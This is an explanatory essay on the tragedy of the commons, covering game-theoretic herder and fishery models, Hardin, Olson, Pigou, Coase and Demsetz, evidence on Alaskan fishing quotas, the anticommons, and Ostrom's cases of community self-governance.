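# The tragedy of the commons in climate, population and healthcare, and what it means for designing AI that serves many people

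## How individually sensible choices ruin a shared resource

A tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource that happens because each user gains from taking more while the harm is spread among all of them. The usual examples are a pasture where many herders graze their animals and a fishing ground open to anyone. The users need not be foolish or malicious, since each can see the ruin coming and still do best by taking more. The biologist Garrett Hardin named the problem in a 1968 essay, though the reasoning is much older. Writers have since applied it to climate change, population growth and antibiotic resistance, among many other problems.

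### The pasture and the fishery

Aristotle observed that people take the least care of what they share with the most others. *The Banality of the Commons* (Banner, 2018) cites English farming writers who made the same complaint about common fields. Walter Blith, for example, estimated in 1652 that a pasture worth £300 in common would be worth nearly £1,000 if its owner enclosed it.

William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, worked out the incentive behind the complaint. "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" he asked in lectures that he published in 1833 and that The Land magazine quotes. He started with simpler cases. If two people agree to work together and split the proceeds, each gets only half of what their extra effort brings in and bears only half the loss when they slacken, so each has half the motive to work that they would have alone. Similarly,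 two people who share a purse each spend a guinea with as little thought as they would give to half a guinea of their own. The motive shrinks further with more partners, and Lloyd thought it disappears in a very large group because nobody can perceive their own part of the loss.

The same reasoning applies to cattle. A farmer who adds an animal to a private field leaves less grass for the farmer's other animals. On a common, most of the grass the extra animal eats would have fed other people's cattle, so the farmer keeps adding animals well past the point where the owner of a field would stop. Economists call the cost to everyone else an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Lloyd was writing mainly about how many children people have, but his conclusion also holds for pastures. Overuse does not prove that people lack prudence,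 because the fault may lie in how a society distributes the consequences of what they do.

In the summer of 1951, a Canadian government board employed the economist Howard Scott Gordon to survey the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). Gordon found that the fishermen earned little and that landings had not risen in years, though the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. He offered an explanation in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). That paper and a 1955 article by Anthony Scott usually get the credit for the first modern statement of the theory, according to Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990).

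Someone deciding whether to join a fishery looks at the average catch per boat, since that is roughly what they can expect to bring home. But their arrival leaves fewer fish for everyone else, so they add less than the average to the total catch. People keep joining until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing, which leaves no surplus, or rent. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, quotes Gordon's remark that this is why "fishermen are not wealthy" although the sea is so rich.

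Gordon also put the argument into a few equations, which Parent and colleagues reproduce. The fish population P falls as the catch L rises, so P = a − bL. The catch grows with both the fishing effort E and the number of fish, so L = cEP. Each unit of effort costs q. Combining the first two equations gives L = acE/(1 + bcE), which means the catch rises more and more slowly as effort increases. If the first boat on an untouched ground brings in a catch worth four times what the boat costs to run (ac = 4q), the surplus is largest at an effort of 1/(bc). But boats keep arriving until effort reaches 3/(bc), three times as much, where the catch is only one and a half times as large and the surplus is zero.

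At that point, a quarter of the original fish remain. The fishermen have lost value, and Karpoff stresses that such a loss can occur even where nobody has physically depleted the resource. Gordon's equations describe only an equilibrium. According to Parent and colleagues, the biologist Milner Schaefer tied them to a proper account of how fish populations grow three years later.

### The model with n herders

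In Gordon's model, newcomers entirely ignore their own effect on the average catch. That describes one boat among thousands fairly well, but not a herder who owns a tenth of the cattle on a pasture, because that herder also suffers a tenth of the damage. Some simple game theory covers the cases in between.

Suppose n herders share a pasture. Herder i keeps g_i animals, and the herds total G animals. Each animal is worth K − G, so a lone animal would be worth K − 1, and each additional animal lowers the worth of every other by 1. Herder i earns g_i(K − G).

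A herder who adds an animal gains that animal's worth, K − G, and loses 1 on each of the g_i animals already in the herd. It pays to add animals until the two are equal:

g_i = K − G

The right-hand side is the same for everybody, so all the herders keep the same number g, and G = ng. Substituting gives g = K − ng, and therefore

g = K/(n + 1) and G = nK/(n + 1).

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Each animal is then worth K/(n + 1), and the whole herd nK²/(n + 1)².

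If the herders could choose the total together, they would pick the G that makes G(K − G) as large as possible. That is K/2, half of what the pasture could hold, and it is worth K²/4. Dividing the first total by the second gives the share of the best possible value that survives when everyone decides alone:

4n/(n + 1)²

*Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a chapter of a game theory text, derives the same result with K set to 1.

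Take K = 110 and ten herders. Each keeps 10 animals, which makes 100 in all. An animal is worth 10, and the whole herd 1,000. With 55 animals on the pasture each would be worth 55 and the herd 3,025. The ten herders own nearly twice as many animals as they should and get a third of the money. The damage depends heavily on how many people share the pasture (fractions stand for an animal that grazes for part of the season):

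| Herders | Animals in all | Worth of each | Total worth | Share of the best total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 3,025 | 100% |
| 2 | 73.3 | 36.7 | 2,689 | 89% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 100 | 108.9 | 1.1 | 119 | 4% |

At the best herd size of 55, each of the ten herders has 5.5 animals. A herder who adds one more gains an animal worth 54 and loses 5.5 on the animals they already had, a profit of 48.5. The other nine herders lose 49.5 between them, which is the externality. The group as a whole loses only 1, so the first additions to the best herd look harmless. Once the pasture carries 100 animals, a herder who removed one would lose 1, and the others would gain 90 between them.

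Restraint by one person achieves very little. Suppose one of the ten herders cuts back from 10 animals to 5 and stays there. The grass improves, so the other nine find it profitable to keep 10.5 each, and the pasture holds 99.5 animals instead of 100. The restrained herder's earnings fall from 100 to 52.5, while each of the others earns slightly more than before. Karpoff draws the same lesson from Gordon's fishery, where a fisher who holds back cannot keep others from entering.

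As the number of herders, n, grows, the worth of an animal falls towards zero, which is Gordon's result. *Understanding property rights through the lens of game theory* treats open access, where nobody has the right or the power to restrict use, as the limit when the number of users becomes very large. In the paper's two-herder case, the herders already overgraze, but each still takes some account of the damage, so part of the surplus remains.

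*Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* also shows this result when people choose only whether to use a resource, such as a toll-free road, and not how much of it to take. Staying away is worth 0.1 to each person, and using the road is worth 1.1 minus 0.1 for each person on it. The total benefit is highest with five people on the road, who get 0.6 each. But a sixth would still gain by joining them, and people keep joining until there are nine or ten. With ten, each gets 0.1, the same as for staying away, so the road benefits no one.

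K/2 is the best herd size for the herders, but it is best for everyone only if nobody outside the group has a stake in how many animals they keep. The chapter shows that nearly the same mathematics describes companies that sell the same product. Each company produces more than is best for the companies as a group, so the price falls and their customers benefit.

### Which situations need new incentives, and which need trust

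People often use "tragedy of the commons" for any case where a group fails to get what all its members want. A broader term is "coordination failure", which means any outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could have reached together. Coordination failures have different causes, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. A good test is whether a person would cooperate if they were certain that everyone else would. If so, the group needs only trust. If not, something has to change the incentives to defect.

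In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. The game extends to any number of players. In one simple version, each player starts with 1 and can give it up to provide 2 to every other player. Ten players get 18 each if all cooperate and 1 each if all defect, but a player who defects while the other nine cooperate gets 19. Trusting the others to cooperate does not remove the incentive to defect, but a fine of 2 for defecting would. Situations in which each person does better by not cooperating, yet all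 do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives each hunter 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they split up, the one who hunts stag gets nothing and the other gets 2. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag will do the same, since 4 is more than 2, so the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other will do. It takes a lot of doubt to prevent cooperation with these payoffs, because hunting stag is the better bet whenever the chance that the other will do so is above one in three. A credible promise can be enough to get both to cooperate, without any change to the payoffs.

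A threshold game lies somewhere between. Suppose that ten villagers need a bridge worth 3 to each of them, and that it gets built only if at least six contribute 1 each. If nobody else is paying, a single contribution is wasted, so a village with no bridge can stay that way. If exactly six are paying, none of them wants to stop, because stopping would save 1 and lose 3. Trust that others will contribute can therefore get the bridge built. But the villagers also need some way to share the burden, because everyone would rather be among the four who cross for free. If the bridge needs all ten contributions, nobody can cross for free and the game becomes a stag hunt.

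Common-pool resources and public goods are kinds of good, and each can give rise to more than one game. A common-pool resource is hard to fence off, and one person's use depletes it for others, so too many boats can exhaust a fishery. Everyone enjoys a public good whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use does not diminish it. Karpoff's examples are a radio signal and national defence. People take too much from common-pool resources and contribute too little to public goods.

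Protecting an ordinary common-pool resource requires changing the incentives, and trust alone can make things worse. In the herder model, a herder who expects the other nine to keep 10 animals each does best by keeping 10. A herder who is sure they will keep only 5 each does best by keeping 32 or 33. Their restraint leaves more grass, which makes exploiting them more profitable.

Public goods vary more. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, describes farmers who can each pay towards an irrigation project that waters everyone's land. Whatever the others do, each farmer earns more by free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, so the remedy is again incentives. A public good that arrives only once enough people have paid creates a threshold game.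 Some public goods pose no dilemma. Heckathorn (1996) points out that when a good is valuable enough, or contributing to it is cheap enough, a person who withholds their contribution loses more than they save, so people contribute out of self-interest. Knowing that a good is a dyke or a vaccine therefore isn't enough to choose a remedy, because the same good can pose a different kind of problem at a lower price.

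### Why playing again helps, and why it helps large groups less

The argument so far treats the choice as a single event, but real herders meet again next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that repetition lets players reward or punish what others did earlier. This can sustain cooperation among people who care only about themselves.

In the herder model, suppose the ten herders agree to keep the best total herd of 55, and that if anyone breaks the agreement, they all permanently return to keeping 10 animals each. A herder who keeps the agreement earns 302.5 every season. The most profitable way to break it is to put about 30 animals on the pasture, which earns 915 once and 100 in each later season. The herder gains an extra 612.5 now but loses 202.5 every season from then on, so breaking the agreement isn't worthwhile if the herder values next season's income at 75% or more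 of this season's. This only works if there is no known last season. If there is one, nobody can be punished for breaking the agreement in that season, so everyone will break it then. The threat of punishment therefore has no force in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

The 75% figure is for ten herders. For n herders it is (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), which gives 53% for two, 96% for a hundred and 99.6% for a thousand. A big group can keep an agreement going this way only if its members are extremely patient, because each member's share of the proceeds is small compared with the gain from one season of cheating.

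That calculation makes cooperation in large groups look easier than it is, because it assumes that everyone sees a breach at once. When only two herders share a pasture, each knows that any animal he doesn't own belongs to the other. With a thousand herders, a thin pasture may be caused by one cheat, fifty smaller ones or a dry spring, so herders who punish on suspicion will sometimes destroy an agreement that everybody was keeping. Overgrazing in return also hurts the other 998 herders just as much as it hurts the cheat. A village can target the culprit instead, by shunning them or refusing to help with their harvest, but people have to know who did it and expect to deal with that person again. Neither condition holds where users are anonymous or come and go.

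### What the result depends on

The herder model leads to ruin because it assumes that no rule limits how much the n herders use the pasture, that they all decide at the same moment without talking beforehand, and that each cares only about their own income. Removing any one of these assumptions can change the outcome.

Self-interest matters most directly. Ten herders who each counted the others' losses as their own would stop at 55 animals without any rule. A limit of five or six animals each would bring the herd to about the same size, provided that somebody enforced it. Talk is a less certain remedy. Under the model's assumptions, a promise to keep 5 animals is not binding and does not change the profit from keeping 32, though the same kind of promise would be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt.

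The model also depends on crowding. If the pasture were so large that one more animal lowered nobody's yield, there would be no externality, and it wouldn't matter who could graze there. The model assumes identical herders, too. Karpoff notes that later economists dropped this assumption for the open-access fishery and found that some of the value then remains.

People disputed how often real resources meet these conditions long before anyone wrote down the equations. Defenders of the English common fields replied to critics like Blith that the fields were never open to all, because established norms governed who could graze what, and Banner reports that historians still argue over it. The wider family of models has a mixed record at best. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who had spent much of her career studying people who share a resource without ruining it, wrote in *Analyzing Collective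 Action* (2009) of "repeated evidence that early theoretical predictions have not been supported".

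## The view that shared resources need coercion, taxes or owners

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), Hardin argued that a shared resource survives only where a rule or an owner limits what people take, and that appeals to conscience are self-defeating. Economists had already studied the problem for decades and had more exact ideas about what the rule should be.

### Hardin's essay

Hardin's essay opens with an argument about the nuclear arms race by Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, two scientists who had advised the American government. They had written that both sides were gaining military power while losing security, and that this dilemma had no technical solution. Hardin defined a technical solution as a change in the techniques of natural science that requires little or no change in people's values. He thought a whole class of problems lacked one, and his simple example was noughts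 and crosses. A player cannot learn to beat an opponent who understands the game perfectly. The player could drug the opponent, but that would mean abandoning the game. Hardin put population growth, his main concern, in the same class.

Hardin then borrowed Lloyd's pasture and put rough numbers on it. A herdsman gains nearly +1 from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the group's −1 loss from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals. Hardin concluded that each herdsman must increase his herd "without limit", but his arithmetic doesn't support this because it keeps the gain fixed at +1, and an animal is worth less on a crowded pasture. The ten herders in the model end up poor, but they stop at 100 animals because one more would not benefit its owner.

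Polluters put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. Hardin pointed out that private property can make pollution worse, because a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream may see muddying the water as a natural right. Air and flowing water are hard to fence, so Hardin wanted laws or taxes that would make treating waste cheaper than dumping it.

Hardin thought the government could either sell resources like the crowded national parks or keep them public and ration entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He found every option objectionable, but thought that refusing to choose meant losing the parks.

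Hardin's general remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected. Nobody tries to stop bank robbery by appealing to the robber's sense of responsibility. Coercion can also be mild. A city can use meters and fines to make long parking expensive without forbidding it. In the herder model, people might vote for a limit that they would not observe alone, because a herder who cuts back alone loses nearly half of their income, while a rule that holds everyone to 5.5 animals raises each herder's earnings from 100 to 302.5.

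Hardin defended private property in a similar way. He admitted that inheritance is unfair, but wrote that "injustice is preferable to total ruin". He also complained that people reject reforms for being imperfect without asking whether the existing system is any better.

### Why Hardin distrusted conscience

Hardin argued that when people sharing a commons are asked to hold back for the common good, those who do lose ground to those who don't, so over time fewer people respond to such appeals. His example was family size, where people who have fewer children out of conscience leave fewer children to inherit that conscience. He claimed that the same argument applies to any commons.

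Even a small disadvantage can make restrained people a minority if it lasts. Suppose 99 people in 100 restrain themselves, and each leaves 10% fewer like-minded successors than an unrestrained person does. The ratio of restrained to unrestrained people shrinks by a tenth every generation, and the restrained are a minority after 44 generations. If they leave 50% fewer successors, this takes seven generations.

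For this to happen, people must get their attitude toward restraint from particular predecessors, such as their parents or whoever they imitate. Hardin said it made no difference whether the attitude passes through genes or through teaching, but if all children learn restraint at the same school, the share of restrained people does not depend on who had the most children.

For restraint to die out, it must also leave people with fewer successors. Having a smaller family does this by definition. A herder who keeps fewer animals loses income but may still raise just as many conscientious children. That herder's restraint dies out only if poorer herders lose their place on the pasture or if neighbours copy whoever earns the most. Both are plausible, but Hardin did not show that either happens.

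He also assumed that restrained and unrestrained people share one resource. If ten restrained herders had their own pasture, they would earn 302.5 each while their neighbours on an ordinary common earned 100, so people who copied success would copy restraint. The argument is therefore strongest for a single open resource whose users can see each other's profits and copy the most successful. It does not prove that conscience always disappears.

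Hardin's second objection to appeals to conscience doesn't depend on inheritance. He thought such an appeal carries two messages: people who refuse will face open condemnation, and people who comply will suspect that everyone else takes them for fools. He linked this "double bind" to a theory about the causes of schizophrenia that psychiatrists have since largely abandoned. But his simpler point still holds, because people do resent making sacrifices that others exploit.

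### Why large groups rarely organise themselves

The economist Mancur Olson had already explained, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Suppose a dyke costs 100 to build and is worth 1,000 in total to the landowners behind it. With five equal landowners, each gains 200, so any one of them would build it alone if the others refused. With a hundred, each gains 10, so none would build it alone. But if one of the hundred owns half the land, that person gains 500 and has good reason to build the dyke, and the other 99 get it free, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

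Mancur Olson concluded that large groups need either coercion or a separate reward that only contributors receive, such as cheap insurance for members of an association. His best example was the trade union. He wrote that more than 90% of members would not attend meetings, yet more than 90% would vote to make membership and dues compulsory. This fits Hardin's idea of agreed coercion well.

Group size matters because each person's benefit in a large group is usually small compared with the cost of acting. But if the dyke were worth 200 to each of the hundred landowners, any one of them would gain by building it alone.

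### A tax equal to the harm

Arthur Cecil Pigou, an economist at Cambridge, proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that governments tax activities that harm other people. The right tax on each unit equals the harm that one more unit would do to others when the activity is at the level that is best for society as a whole.

In the herder model, let each herder pay a tax t per animal. Herder i now earns g_i(K − G − t), and adds animals until g_i = K − G − t. With n identical herders this gives

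G = n(K − t)/(n + 1).

The best total is K/2. Setting G equal to K/2 and solving for t gives

t = K(n − 1)/(2n).

For K = 110 and ten herders, the tax is 49.5 per animal, which is what the other nine lose in total when one herder adds an animal to the best herd. With the tax, each herder keeps 5.5 animals, and the herd is worth 3,025 instead of 1,000.

However, most of that money goes to the tax collector. The tax raises 2,722.5 and leaves each herder with 30.25, compared with 100 before there was any rule. The herders therefore have good reason to oppose the tax, even though it triples the value of their pasture, unless they get the money back. A fixed payment of 272.25 to each herder would raise their income to 302.5. The payment has to be fixed because a rebate that grew with herd size would undo part of the tax.

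### Bargaining and ownership

Ronald Coase questioned whether a tax was always necessary. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he considered a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. If the law makes clear who has which rights, and bargaining costs nothing, the two will agree on the number of cattle that is worth most to them jointly, and the law will determine only who pays whom.

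The herders in the model's crowded pasture could all gain from such a deal. If a herder removes one of the 100 animals, he loses 1 and the other nine herders together gain 90. But each of the nine would rather let the others pay. And if strangers are free to bring cattle, paying one herder to leave makes room for another. Coase himself stressed that bargaining is usually expensive, so how the law first assigns rights matters a great deal.

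Harold Demsetz argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967) that a single owner removes the need for most of this bargaining. Someone who owned the whole pasture would bear all the losses from overgrazing, and so would keep 55 animals. The owner would also have a reason to protect next year's grass, because a ruined field sells for less. Demsetz thought that people create property rights once the gains exceed the cost of marking and defending them. His example was the Montagnais, an Indigenous people of eastern Canada, who developed family hunting territories as the fur trade made beavers more valuable.

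### What catch quotas achieved

Regulators can divide up the right to fish, even though they can't fence the ocean. Before 1995, they limited the total halibut catch off Alaska but left boats to compete for shares of it until the season closed, so every crew had a reason to race. By the early 1990s, the season lasted only a few days a year. The Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, a summary by a group that promotes fishing quotas, puts the catch in those few days at about 43 million pounds.

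The regional regulator gave individuals a percentage of each year's catch, which they could sell. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Halibut/Sablefish IFQ Program* lists excess boats, poor product quality and conflict between fishermen among the problems the council wanted to solve.

*The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota Program* (Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, 2019) reviews the programme's first twenty years. Seasons grew to more than eight months. By 2014, the number of boats had fallen by 73% for halibut and by 67% for sablefish, a deep-water species under the same programme. Processors used to freeze most of the halibut because it all arrived at once. The share they sold fresh rose from 20% just before the quotas began to 60% in 2013 and 2014. Szymkowiak and colleagues do not claim that quotas caused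 all of these changes, since they had no similar fishery without quotas to compare it with.

In *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* (2017), Birkenbach describes how she and two colleagues compared 39 American fisheries that adopted catch quotas with similar ones that did not. On average, quotas added about a month to the time it took to land 80% of the catch. The season became shorter in a handful of fisheries, which tended to involve cheaper species. Crews may have caught these quickly to leave more time for valuable ones.

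Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, studied 11,135 fisheries around the world between 1950 and 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of its previous maximum. About 27% of all fisheries met that definition in 2003, but the rate among the 121 with tradable quotas was about half that among the rest. Governments might have given quotas to fisheries that were already healthier, so the researchers also compared quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or for related species. The collapse rate was still about seven percentage points lower in the fisheries with quotas.

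That result is good evidence for combining quotas with a scientific limit on the total catch, but weaker evidence for ownership alone, because the comparison fisheries may have had no effective limit. The catch is also only a rough guide to how many fish remain, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge. In Alaska, regulators had to keep lowering the halibut limit during the programme's second decade, despite the quotas.

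### Who gained from the quotas

The first Alaskan quotas were free. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program in Alaska*, they went to people who had owned or leased boats with recorded landings. Later entrants had to buy quota, and Szymkowiak and colleagues report that its price rose substantially while new entry slowed. The first owners could collect much of the fishery's future value when they sold.

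Many owners stopped fishing without selling their quota. The council wanted owners to be on board, but it let most of the first recipients hire a skipper instead. Hired skippers landed 13% of the halibut in 1995 and 46% in 2010. The owner typically kept 50–60% of the revenue, and the skipper had to pay the trip's costs out of the rest.

Several thousand crew jobs probably disappeared. Crew members who kept theirs told the reviewers that the work felt safer and seasonal earnings were generally higher, although their share of the revenue had fallen. Villages without an airport or a road had handled about a quarter of the halibut before the quotas and almost none by the late 2000s.

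England's enclosures raised the same question on a larger scale. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2022) found that enclosure led to higher crop yields and more unequal landholding. Both can happen in the model. Someone who took over the ten herders' pasture could pay each herder the 100 they used to earn and still keep 2,025, but ownership alone doesn't require the new owner to pay them.

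Hardin's defence of injustice does not settle this, because ruin could usually have been avoided without unfairness. The Alaskan council set aside part of the catch in the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands for Bering Sea villages. It could also have given shares to crews and to villages elsewhere, or auctioned the quotas. A secure share removes the reason to race for fish, no matter who receives it first. Protecting particular groups afterwards is harder. The council limited how much quota one person could hold and reserved some for small boats. These restrictions helped to preserve a varied fleet, but Szymkowiak and colleagues note that they also gave up part of the efficiency gain.

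### What regulators want and what they know

Whoever sets the tax or catch limit may serve the wrong interests. Hardin raised this problem himself, quoting the Latin question about who will watch the watchmen. He called for "corrective feedbacks" to keep officials honest, but did not say what they should be. Olson's argument suggests the problem is worse, because a few boat owners with a lot at stake will organise to influence a regulator, while millions of people with a small interest in healthy seas will not.

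Ownership is a partial answer. As Costello and colleagues point out, fishermen who race for a common catch have reason to lobby for a higher limit. Owners of permanent shares have less reason to, because their shares lose value if the fish run out. But they also have reason to defend their exemptions and keep newcomers out.

Regulators may also know too little to set the right tax or limit. In the herder model, the ideal tax is 49.5 per animal, but any tax between 0 and 99 makes the pasture worth more in total than no tax does. The model assumes, though, that the regulator can count every animal and that the grass grows equally well every year. A fishery regulator has to estimate a stock that nobody can see, and a catch limit that is too high for several years can do lasting damage.

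A lack of information can also make it hard to tell who is losing. The Alaskan council wanted to remove excess fishing capacity but never defined how much was excessive. Twenty years later it still had no systematic data on crew numbers, crew pay or the costs of fishing, so Szymkowiak and colleagues had to ask a focus group of 18 people how the crews had fared.

### Too many owners

Property rights can also cause underuse. Suppose ten people each have the right to charge a fee for every animal on the pasture, and a herder needs permission from all ten. Herders bring animals until an animal is worth just enough to cover the combined fees. If the other nine owners charge 90 between them, the tenth earns the most by charging 10. The same is true for each owner, so the fees add up to 100, only 10 animals graze, and the owners collect 1,000 in total. A single owner would charge 55, attract 55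 animals and collect 3,025.

This mirrors the original tragedy, in which ten herders kept 100 animals and also earned 1,000. An owner who raises the fee ignores the revenue that the other owners lose, just as a herder who adds an animal ignores the other herders' losses. James Buchanan and Yong Yoon worked out the symmetry in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000).

The legal scholar Michael Heller named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). After the fall of communism, he noticed that many shops in Eastern European cities stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks outside. So many agencies and private parties held rights over each shop that a new business struggled to get permission from all of them. Heller later gave the example of medieval nobles who each charged a toll on their own stretch of the Rhine. With Rebecca Eisenberg, he warned that overlapping patents could block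 medical research, though some later surveys of scientists did not show that effect.

The danger arises when a single use of the resource needs every owner's permission, so any one of them can block it. But if ten people divide a pasture into ten fields, each can graze their own field without asking the other nine. Alaska's quota holders can likewise catch their share without one another's consent.

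## The view that users can govern a shared resource themselves

Taxes, catch limits and property titles usually depend on a government. Elinor Ostrom argued that the people who use a resource can often do much of the governing themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), she described villagers and farmers who had written and enforced their own rules for centuries, and tried to work out what their arrangements had in common.

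### Hardin's pasture had no rules

Hardin asked his readers to picture a pasture "open to all". Ostrom and other critics, much like the defenders of the English common fields, replied that such a pasture is open access rather than a commons, because a known group holds the rights to a commons and limits its use. Hardin eventually conceded that he should have called his subject the "unmanaged" commons.

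Villagers in Törbel, Switzerland, owned their fields privately and their summer pasture jointly. In 1517 they ruled that nobody could send more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. The official who enforced the rule kept half of every fine. All the cows went up together, so counting them was easy, and the count also decided how much cheese each family received. The rule limited each family's herd by its supply of hay, which was hard to fake, rather than by the ideal number of cows for the pasture. Ostrom reports that the land kept its productivity for centuries.

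The ten herders in the model are a closed group and still lose two-thirds of the value of their pasture, so limiting who can use a resource is not enough to protect it. Törbel had a closed group too, but it also had a limit on use and somebody to enforce it. Hardin's phrase "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" describes this arrangement fairly well, so the main disagreement is whether users can supply the coercion without a government.

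In theory, users should struggle to govern a shared resource themselves. A good rule benefits all the herders, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so writing one is a public good, and so is catching people who break it. Herders too selfish to limit their herds should also be too selfish to sit through meetings or patrol the pasture. Ostrom acknowledged this problem in her chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), but pointed out that some users clearly do both.

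The same chapter explains how such users can have property rights without being owners in Demsetz's sense. It separates the rights to enter a resource, harvest from it, manage it, exclude others and sell any of these rights. The political scientist Edella Schlager found that fishermen in coastal waters could organise themselves if they had the rights to enter, harvest and manage. The right to exclude others helped further, but the right to sell mattered less than economists had claimed.

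### Water turns in Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, share the Turia River, which can flood one year and run very low in another. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two of its canals met in a monastery to approve formal rules. These covered who had a right to water, how to share it in bad years, who would maintain the canals and how breaches would be punished. Many of the customs behind the rules were older.

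The right to water belongs to the land. The river is usually low, and when it is, the farmers along a canal open their gates in a fixed order from its head to its tail. A farmer may take as much as the crops need but may not waste any, and anyone who isn't ready when their turn comes must wait for the next round. In a severe drought, officials give priority to the crops that need water most and limit how long each gate stays open.

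The farmers on each canal elect a syndic, who must also farm land there and who employs a few guards. The farmers keep watch too, because whoever is next in line is usually nearby, waiting for the water. Disputes go to the Water Tribunal, which meets without lawyers on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The syndic of the canal in dispute steps aside, and the other syndics decide on the spot in front of a crowd.

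Books of fines survive from Castellón, where farmers had a similar system. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and other farmers brought the rest. The accuser kept a third of the fine and the syndic took the remainder. Two-thirds of offenders appear only once in a year's records.

Ostrom used the records to make a rough estimate of how often people stole water. About 1,000 irrigators each had roughly 25 chances a year to steal, or 25,000 in total, and the books list about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. The guards must have missed some thefts, and nobody knows how many, but even if they caught only one in four, the rate was about 3%.

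The fines cannot explain such good behaviour, because they came to a few pennies at most, while stolen water could sometimes save a whole season's crop. But getting caught also ended the theft and embarrassed the thief in front of people he would probably deal with for the rest of his life.

### Eight principles

Ostrom found no specific rule that all her successful cases shared. Even the Spanish systems, which were fairly close together, differed widely. In Alicante, for example, farmers bought and sold water at a Sunday auction, while in Valencia water rights were tied to the land. So she looked for more general features and listed eight "design principles". She called the list speculative and did not claim that every item was necessary.

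| Principle | What it changes for a user |
| --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Outsiders can't take what members save, so restraint is worth more |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with burdens in line with benefits | Those who do more of the work get more of the resource |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | People can repair a bad rule instead of breaking it |
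| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Cheats expect detection, and honest users learn whether others comply |
| Penalties that start small and rise with the offence | A first offender has reason to return to the rules, and a persistent one may face banishment |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | An honest mistake need not end someone's cooperation |
| Outside authorities let users make their own rules | Someone who dislikes a local rule can't simply get officials to overturn it |
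| For larger systems, smaller groups organised within bigger ones | Neighbours settle local matters, and a wider body deals with effects on other groups |

Monitoring is the most puzzling item on Ostrom's list, because the person who catches a cheat does work that benefits everyone else. She thought well-designed rules make monitoring easy, as when two farmers meet at a canal gate to change turns and each can see whether the other is taking extra water. Some monitors also get paid, like the guards in Japanese village forests, who could demand cash and sake from intruders.

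Her third explanation is that monitoring gives farmers information. A farmer who is willing to obey the rules as long as most others do needs to know whether they are obeying, and can find out by watching the canal. This makes monitoring worthwhile even on a day when nobody cheats.

People who cooperate on this basis don't have to abandon an agreement after one breach, as the herders in the model threaten to do. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka secretly took wood from the common forest, and almost everyone knew it. Witnesses kept quiet because they thought their neighbours were desperate and the forest could withstand it for a while. Shiwa was much stricter during a severe drought, when a farmer who broke a dike could do great harm to the others. All the men patrolled the dikes every night until the emergency was over.

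### How the principles fit later cases

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies and coded 77 cases. They recorded whether each case had succeeded and which principles it met, wherever the study gave enough information.

Every principle was more common among the successful groups. The difference was largest for monitors who answered to the users, which 27 of 29 successful groups had, compared with 1 of 9 failed groups. Clear rules about who could use the resource were present in 31 of 33 successes and 8 of 30 failures, and graduated penalties in 13 of 17 successes and 7 of 19 failures. The difference was smallest for organisation at several levels, which was present in 27 of 31 successes and 13 of 20 failures.

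This shows fairly convincingly that the principles are associated with success, but not that they cause it. The reviewers worked at Ostrom's university and relied on what each study reported. A researcher who knows the theory may be quicker to notice the guards in a thriving forest. Cause and effect can also run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards tended to be in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards once the forest was in trouble.

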